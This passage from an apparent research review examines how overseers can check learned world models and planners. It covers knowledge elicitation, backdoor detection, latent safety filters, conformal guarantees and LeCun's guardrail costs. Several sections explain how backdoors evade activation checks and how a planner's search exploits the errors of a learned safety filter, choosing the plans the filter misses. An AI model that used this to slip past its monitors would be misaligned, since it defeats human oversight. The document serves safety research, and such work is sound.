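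*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest figures for eliciting knowledge from activations. Its method finds internal features linked to an answer, keeps those that make the model more likely to give it, and strengthens them. The paper reports an average accuracy of 84.7%, compared with 78.5% for CCS, but the results in its table average about 83.4% and 74.0%.

The larger problem is that the method, as the paper defines it, uses the correct answer to choose the features. It selects features that make the model give that answer, and it is judged successful when the model does so. The same procedure might push the model towards a wrong answer if someone supplied one. MechELK therefore shows that people can steer a model towards an answer they already have, which is little help to an overseer who doesn't know whether the cup will fall.

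The strongest recent result outside language comes from anomaly detection. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) looked for *backdoors*, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. For example, a small checkerboard pattern might make an image classifier label any picture as an aeroplane.

Their method makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it measures the model's loss on the suspicious input and on a set of trusted inputs. If the model handles them all the same way, the losses tend to rise and fall together. If the suspicious input triggers a backdoor, the model relies on different weights for it, so the loss on that input moves more independently.

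In tests on image classifiers, the method's defence rating averaged 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It also reached AUROCs of at least 0.98 on language models, including some whose backdoors were designed to evade checks on the models' activations. Like other mechanistic anomaly detection methods, it doesn't show what will happen to the cup.

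The method would need some adaptation to work on a JEPA. Keenan and colleagues compute the loss against the label the classifier chose, but a latent forecast has no label, and using the forecast itself as the target would make the loss zero. An overseer could instead track the forecast's distance from the goal latent. A planner might also find a harmful plan that works through entirely normal processing, leaving no anomaly to detect.

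### Two bowling videos

Apart from those image backdoors, all of these results come from language models. In *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, Chereddy (2026) applied the idea of latent knowledge to a 12-layer video network trained to name human actions. The network gave the label "bowling" to two test clips, one in which the ball hit the pins and one in which it went into the gutter. Chereddy tested whether the network also represented the outcome, which the label doesn't include.

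A linear probe perfectly separated the strike and gutter clips as early as the first layer. Chereddy rightly treats this as a failure, since the probe could use any superficial difference between two videos. The distance between the two clips' activations rose from about 75 at layer 5 to more than 250 at the last layer. Copying parts of the network's activity on the strike clip into its processing of the gutter clip reproduced some of that difference.

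Chereddy concludes that the network computes success and failure internally. One pair of videos can't establish this, because the later layers might be amplifying a difference in the bowler, the camera angle or the motion. A more convincing test would use many pairs and check the result on new clips. Because the network classified finished videos, the experiment also doesn't show whether a predictor represents an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

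### What is the opposite of a latent forecast?

CCS needs two inputs of which exactly one is true. A latent such as (3, 3) isn't a statement, and its negative, (−3, −3), doesn't mean "the cup is not upright" and probably doesn't match any real frame. Several substitutes for the true/false pair are possible, but each changes what the method measures.

An overseer might pair the forecasts for two opposite actions, such as pushing a cup left and pushing it right. But both pushes might topple the cup, or neither. If neither does, a perfectly accurate probe gives both a probability of 0, and its loss is $(0 - 1)^2 + 0^2 = 1$. A probe that detects only the direction of the push gives 1 and 0, for a loss of 0, so the method would favour it over the accurate probe.

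Mirror images come closer to a real negation. If we reflect the current frame and the sideways part of the action, then forecast from both the original and the reflection, "the cup ends up on the left" will be true in only one of them, unless the cup lands exactly in the middle. But "the gripper ends up on the left" also switches, so the search may find that instead. Reflection also doesn't negate "the cup falls over", because a toppled cup is still toppled in a mirror image.

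A verbal reader could let the overseer use CCS with actual statements. The overseer would give the reader the forecast, once with "The cup is upright" and once with "The cup is not upright", and apply CCS to the reader's activations. Any direction CCS found would therefore be in the reader's activations rather than in the forecast.

A simulator can produce two scenes that are identical except that the cup is upright in one and toppled in the other. These are good contrast pairs, and they come with labels because the person who made them knows which scene is which. It would make sense to use those labels, since probes trained on labels did better than CCS on the quirky models. The pairs would still help, as matched videos do, by cancelling out everything the two scenes share.

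A simulator would also allow a direct test of elicitation on forecasts. In some episodes, the cup would topple in plain view, and a picture of an upright cup would then cover the camera. A world model with memory would forecast the next latents. Researchers would train one probe only on ordinary episodes and another on both kinds, with labels from the simulator's record of the cup. If only the second probe worked on new covered episodes, the forecast would contain the fact that the cup had toppled, and the first probe would have failed to elicit it. If both failed, the fact might be missing from the forecast or stored in a form that neither probe could read.

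## Do the checks hold when a planner searches for forecasts that pass them?

Researchers tested most of the earlier checks on recorded or random actions. A planner instead compares hundreds or thousands of forecasts and acts on the one that scores best. A forecast can score well because the plan is good or because the model made an error in the plan's favour. The more plans the planner compares, the more such errors it will find.

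### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose 1,000 plans would all work equally well, and the model's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, and the highest of 1,000 such errors averages 3.2. The chosen plan therefore looks, on average, 3.2 standard deviations better than it is, even though the model has no bias. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

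| Plans compared | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

Real plans differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1, like the error, the winner scores about 4.6 above average, and half of that is real. If the standard deviation of true quality is 3, only about a tenth of the lead is error. Searching is still worthwhile, but the winner's score overstates its quality on average. Real errors aren't independent, because similar plans tend to share them. This reduces the effective number of draws, but the cross-entropy method samples new plans near its best ones, so if it finds a group of overrated plans, it will concentrate on them.

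A check on the plans has the same problem. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 plans would topple the cup, and the check misses 2% of those. Two toppling plans pass, along with the 900 harmless ones. A planner that chose among them at random would topple the cup about once in 450 tries. But toppling the cup may be the quickest way to get it near the goal. If so, the two bad plans rank highest and the planner always picks one of them, although the check's miss rate is still 2%.

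If the check is part of the planner's search, the planner gets thousands of attempts per step to find a forecast that passes. Applying the check only to the planner's top choice, and switching control to a backup if that choice fails, limits the planner to one attempt per step.

### Average error and control can part ways

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, work out which errors matter to a planner. Let $\hat D(u)$ be the forecast distance from the goal after plan $u$, and $D(u)$ the true distance. The planner picks the plan $\hat u$ with the smallest forecast distance, while $u^\star$ is the plan that would really end closest. Then

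$$D(\hat u) - D(u^\star) \;\le\; 2\,\sup_u \bigl|\hat D(u) - D(u)\bigr|.$$

To prove this, let $g$ be the largest error on the right-hand side. The chosen plan is at most $g$ worse than it looks, it looks at least as good as $u^\star$, and $u^\star$ looks at most $g$ worse than it is. The chosen plan is therefore at most $2g$ worse than $u^\star$.

In the cup example, the forward push had a forecast squared distance of 2 from the goal. If it topples the cup and leads to (3, 0), the true squared distance is 5. The push to the right, which the model forecasts correctly, would have given 4. The planner pushes forward because 2 is less than 4, and ends up 1 worse off, well within the limit of 2 × 3 = 6.

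Training reduces the predictor's average error over recorded states, but the bound depends on its largest error over all the plans the planner considers. If the planner visits some states up to 100 times as often as they appear in the recordings, the predictor's average squared error can be up to 100 times as large. If the planner reaches states that were never recorded, the average error on the recordings doesn't limit the error there.

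You et al. call a plan that looks good but ends far from the goal a *hole*. Their inequality also includes a term for overestimating the best plan's distance from the goal, which can make the planner pass that plan over, although they argue that only underestimates hurt. An overseer will usually worry more about holes.

The experiments used small latent world models trained on Push-T and Two-Room, with three training runs per setting. Three of the Push-T models had similar validation errors, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but succeeded in 78%, 84% and 92% of episodes. Across all runs, validation error had a rank correlation of 0.024 with success, while a measure of rollout accuracy on the states the planner could reach had a correlation of 0.62. Within one run, the checkpoint with the lowest error succeeded 90% of the time and the one before it succeeded 98% of the time.

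This fits the near-zero correlation that Cheung and He found for LeWorldModel, but the number of runs is small, and choosing models by the better measure did not beat choosing them by success. The paper also claims that the theorem implies a correlation of zero, but the proof shows only that average error can't guarantee good control once the planner leaves the data. The two could still be related in practice.

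### A filter that looks ahead

A *latent safety filter* tries to stop a bad plan whatever its score. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one for a Franka arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any:

1. They trained a DINO-WM world model on 1,300 recordings. In 1,000 of these the arm moved at random, in 150 it lifted the bag safely, and in 150 it spilled.
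2. They labelled the frames by hand and trained a failure classifier $\ell(z)$ on the latents. It is negative if sweets have spilled and positive otherwise.
3. They used the world model to work out from which latents a spill is unavoidable.
4. Fifteen times a second, the filter forecasts the latent that the proposed action would lead to. If that latent is too close to an unavoidable spill, a backup policy takes over.

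Step 3 is a *reachability* calculation. It gives each latent a value

$$V(z) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(\hat z')\Bigr\},$$

where $\hat z'$ is the forecast after action $a$. The value is the worst safety score the robot will meet if it always takes the safest action from here on. Suppose a tilting cup is still standing, with $\ell = 0.5$, and the robot can stop or carry on. If stopping leads to a latent with a value of −0.3 and carrying on to one with −0.8, the cup's value now is −0.3. It hasn't fallen yet, but no action will save it. The latent for the Skittles task has 98,304 numbers, far too many for an exact calculation, so the team approximated $V$ by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

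In a simulated task with two blocks that could topple, the failure classifier detected a failure at step 28, when the blocks had already fallen. The reachability value turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter cut the failure rate from 36% to 20%.

For the Skittles, the team deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations of people lifting the bag by its closed end. The opening was sealed, so the demonstrations included no spills. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. A good policy worked as well with the filter as without it.

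The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth over the table. It failed to prevent spills from Classic and Peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but the predictor had never learned how they move. They also say the filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value can all be wrong.

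### The search inside the filter

The $\max_a$ in the formula means that the filter itself searches over actions. The backup policy learns to choose whichever action the model forecasts to be safest, so it can exploit the model's errors just as a planner does.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a model of a simulated car on recordings that never showed it entering a certain dangerous region. When they rolled the model forward into that region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter trained on such forecasts learns to classify driving into that region as safe.

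Their remedy, UNISafe, counts high uncertainty as a failure. They train five small networks (ten for the car) to predict the next latent from the same recordings, starting from different random weights. The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to disagree elsewhere. If $u$ is their disagreement and $\epsilon$ a threshold, the failure score becomes

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa\,(\epsilon - u)\},$$

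with $\kappa$ a positive constant. The score is negative if the classifier sees a failure or if the networks disagree too much, and the reachability calculation then steers away from both. If even the backup action has high disagreement, an extended version of the filter stops the robot.

The main hardware test was Jenga, in which the arm had to pull a block from a tower and put it on top. The training data contained 480 successes, 90 collapses and 150 recordings without contact. The team then replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. It fell in 82% of the replays with the earlier filter, despite that filter's stricter threshold, and in 8% with UNISafe. UNISafe intervened in 19% of steps and the earlier filter in 8%. This is a large improvement, but the replayed actions were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show whether a planner could find a way around the filter.

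The simulated tests come closer to that. A robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, and the "hard" version varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. One policy, LOMPO, learned entirely inside a world model, with the disagreement subtracted from its reward.

| Policy and version | Filter | Success | Failure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, normal | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
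| DreamerV3, normal | Earlier filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| DreamerV3, normal | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| LOMPO, normal | None | 36% | 63% | 1% |
| LOMPO, normal | UNISafe | 41% | 26% | 33% |
| LOMPO, hard | None | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| LOMPO, hard | UNISafe | 41% | 36% | 23% |

Subtracting uncertainty from the reward didn't make LOMPO safe. One likely reason is that a large enough forecast reward outweighs the penalty, whereas a filter applies its threshold regardless of the reward. UNISafe reduced LOMPO's failures substantially, but more than a third of the hard runs still failed.

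### What a conformal guarantee covers

Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold by conformal calibration, using 30 held-out recordings for Jenga. A new recording of the same kind has a 90% probability of keeping at least 90% of its steps below the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar situations the filter will catch, since nobody has a representative sample of those.

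Mootz and colleagues, whose maze experiment showed how a filter fails when the latent omits an obstacle, calibrate on dangerous actions instead. Their theorem limits the probability of accepting a dangerous action to a chosen level $\delta$, and it requires at least $1/\delta - 1$ recorded dangerous actions, which is 49 for 2% and 999 for 0.1%. The limit applies to each dangerous proposal separately, so a robot that accepts each one with 2% probability has an 87% chance of accepting at least one of 100 independent dangerous proposals.

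Both guarantees assume *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. A planner can easily break this assumption because it selects its pushes. The dangerous pushes in the recordings may come from an arm moving at random, while the planner's are the ones that looked best out of thousands. In the earlier example, the filter missed 2% of toppling plans, and the planner chose only from that 2%.

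Calibrating on the planner's own choices would be better, but it isn't enough if the check is part of the search. A new threshold changes which plans pass, so the planner chooses different ones and the calibration data are out of date again. Someone would have to keep testing the planner and the filter together, and recalibrate whenever either changes.

### Putting error margins into the search

*Pixels to Proofs* allows for forecast errors by using calibrated error bounds to compute a *tube* around each plan, a range of latents that should contain the real one at every step. A plan passes only if a failure classifier accepts the whole tube and the tube stays in the region of latent space that the recordings cover.

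The simulated tests included versions with some of these parts removed. In the cube task, the gripper had to stay below 9 cm while carrying a cube, and in the rope task, two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The table shows how often each method stayed within the limit in about 35 trials per task.

| Method | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without constraints | 0% | 54% |
| Same planner with a latent safety filter | 0% | 37% |
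| Classifier in the search | 25% | 78% |
| Classifier and familiar region in the search | 31% | 69% |
| Classifier, familiar region and tubes | 94% | 100% |

These are some of the most direct results on planners that search under a learned check. When the search used only the classifier, the planner broke the height limit in three-quarters of the runs, probably because the best plan under a constraint often lies right at the limit, where a small forecast error is enough to exceed it. Requiring the plan to stay in the familiar region hardly helped, but the tubes prevented nearly all the violations.

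The latent safety filter of the type Nakamura and colleagues introduced did no better than having no filter on the cube task, and did worse on the rope task. It performed perfectly on a third task, keeping a joint angle within limits. The team that proposed the tubes also set up this comparison, so a more carefully tuned filter might have done better.

The theorem behind the tubes assumes that errors under the planner are exchangeable with errors in the calibration data. The team tried to make this plausible by recording calibration runs with varied starts and goals. The theorem covers only whether the real latent stays in the tube. Whether the classifier judges latents in the tube correctly depends on a separate calibration, which used images that a simulator sampled and labelled.

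The familiar region also has a weakness. It depends on latents but not actions, so an unusual action from an ordinary position can pass. Seo and colleagues compared measures of unfamiliarity on the simulated car. The filter using a measure based only on latents had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.94 for the filter using network disagreement, which depends on both the latent and the action. *Pixels to Proofs* ran its real-robot test using the planner without safety constraints, so the 94% and 100% come only from simulation.

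### Becoming cautious after a surprise

Networks trained on the same recordings can agree and all be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show this with a simulated car that enters a slippery area where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' disagreement hardly changed, and the car hit an obstacle under UNISafe.

As new frames arrive, the robot measures its forecast errors, and the filter computes a radius $q$ from the recent ones. The filter then scores the next action by the *lowest* safety value within that radius of the forecast. Larger errors widen the radius, which lowers the score and makes the filter intervene earlier. The score changes little when the model has been accurate.

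A method called adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. It keeps a running target $\alpha_t$ for how often errors may exceed the radius and updates it by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error was too big for the radius and 0 otherwise. With the paper's values, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, each miss lowers the target by 0.04, which widens the radius, and each hit raises it by 0.01. These changes balance when one error in five is too big.

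This guarantee doesn't require exchangeability, so a planner can't invalidate it by choosing unusual plans. But it covers only long-run averages. With these values, the share of misses can differ from 20% by up to $17/T$ after $T$ steps. After 100 steps, which take about seven seconds on the team's robot, that is 17 percentage points. The misses may also occur on the steps where they matter most.

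Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because a large one would include latents that no real scene produces. Calibrating the cap brings back the exchangeability assumption. With the settings from their hardware test, the combined guarantee is too weak to certify a robot, since it ensures with only 75% probability that errors exceed the radius in at most 45% of steps, plus the $17/T$ term.

The practical results are better than the guarantee. A robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and the team replayed successful and failed throws under four filters, for 480 runs in all. When camera images reached the model late, the best competing filter rescued half as many failed throws as the team's. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, the team's filter and UNISafe both did well, while the other two mostly failed.

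In a simulated task with a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures when conditions changed, but it often stopped the robot from finishing. The new filter also left more runs unfinished, though it completed more than the others. The team describes the new filter as reactive and without a formal safety guarantee. It needs a visible error before the accident, so it can't prevent an accident caused by the first bad forecast.

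### Finding the model's errors on purpose

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) looked for warning signs that show beforehand where a world model will be wrong, without needing labels. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and describe three kinds of error. The encoder and decoder may replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one, the predictor may ignore the action, or a long rollout may drift into impossible events, such as a ball jumping back into play after a goal in Pong.

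They compute three warning signals:

- They re-encode the decoded forecast, as in the earlier test for decoders, and measure how far the latent has moved.
- They measure how much the forecast keeps changing during the last steps of its computation, since their predictor builds each forecast by removing noise gradually.
- They repeat the forecast with different random noise and measure how much the results vary.

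Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals, so each is divided by the typical amount of motion. On about 9,000 recorded sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality. This is good evidence that re-encoding can find poor forecasts. Errors clustered where the training data were sparse.

A planner that avoided high signals would probably make fewer mistakes, but its search would also favor plans with errors that the signals miss. Hansen and Wang instead ranked candidate plans by the re-encoding signal, used the simulator to carry out the plan with the highest signal, and trained the model on the result. This training helps to remove the errors that the search finds.

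With 50 such runs for each of ten new tasks, the model's planning score rose from 0.276 to 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1. Data from expert policies raised it to 0.362, and data from random actions lowered it to 0.228. Each score is based on three episodes per task, so the smaller differences could be noise. On a real robot, trying the plans whose outcomes the model predicts least well would require physical protection or close supervision.

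Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is a problem of data coverage. That seems right for many errors, but more recordings can't supply information that the sensors or the encoder leave out. Hansen and Wang's signals also don't transfer directly to a model like LeWorldModel, which has no decoder and computes each forecast in one pass without noise. MEND's denoising network would be easier to attach, but its tests didn't involve a planner searching for forecasts that pass it either.

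### Guardrail costs

The most ambitious version of these ideas makes the checks part of the agent's goals. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the paper that proposed JEPA, Yann LeCun described an agent that chooses actions by minimising a cost computed on predicted states. Part of the cost is built in and can't be changed by learning. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs. In later talks he called the approach "objective-driven AI" and spoke of guardrails alongside the task. In simplified form, the agent would minimise

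$$C_{\text{task}}(\hat z_H) + \sum_{t}\sum_i \lambda_i\, G_i(\hat z_t),$$

where each guardrail cost $G_i$ is high in states that people want to avoid and $\lambda_i$ is its weight.

In 2025 LeCun restated the idea in response to Geoffrey Hinton, who had suggested giving AI something like a maternal instinct. LeCun named submission to humans and empathy as the main guardrails, along with many simple ones, such as not running people over.

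The proposal is attractive because the guardrails apply to every plan before the robot acts, and a user can't bypass them with a clever prompt, as people do with chatbots' guardrails. Engineers can also add and test one guardrail at a time, much as they made aircraft safer over decades. The filter experiments support a modest version of this claim, since learned checks prevented most of the Skittles spills and Jenga collapses.

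Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2023 that LeCun's paper leaves open the hardest part, which is writing a built-in cost that would keep a very capable agent from working against people. Byrnes argued that nobody knows how to do this. The paper describes the cost as unchangeable, but that doesn't help if the cost is wrong.

The objection is stronger when the states are latents. Nobody can write "don't hurt people" as a formula over 192 unlabelled numbers, so the guardrail has to be a learned classifier, which can fail in all the ways a probe can. The classifier then becomes part of what the planner optimises. If the guardrail is a weighted cost, the task cost can also outweigh it. The planner will choose a risky push that lowers task cost by 3 units and raises guardrail cost by 2. A strict limit avoids this trade, but the cube experiment showed how often a planner can break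 a strict limit when the search leaves no margin for error.

LeCun's side has the stronger argument for hazards that people can label, reproduce and survive. A 9 cm height limit is easy to state, a simulator can supply thousands of violations, and the repair raised compliance from 25% to 94%. But guardrails for empathy and submission have no agreed set of labelled examples to train on, and a capable planner's most dangerous plans may look harmless to the people who would have to label them.
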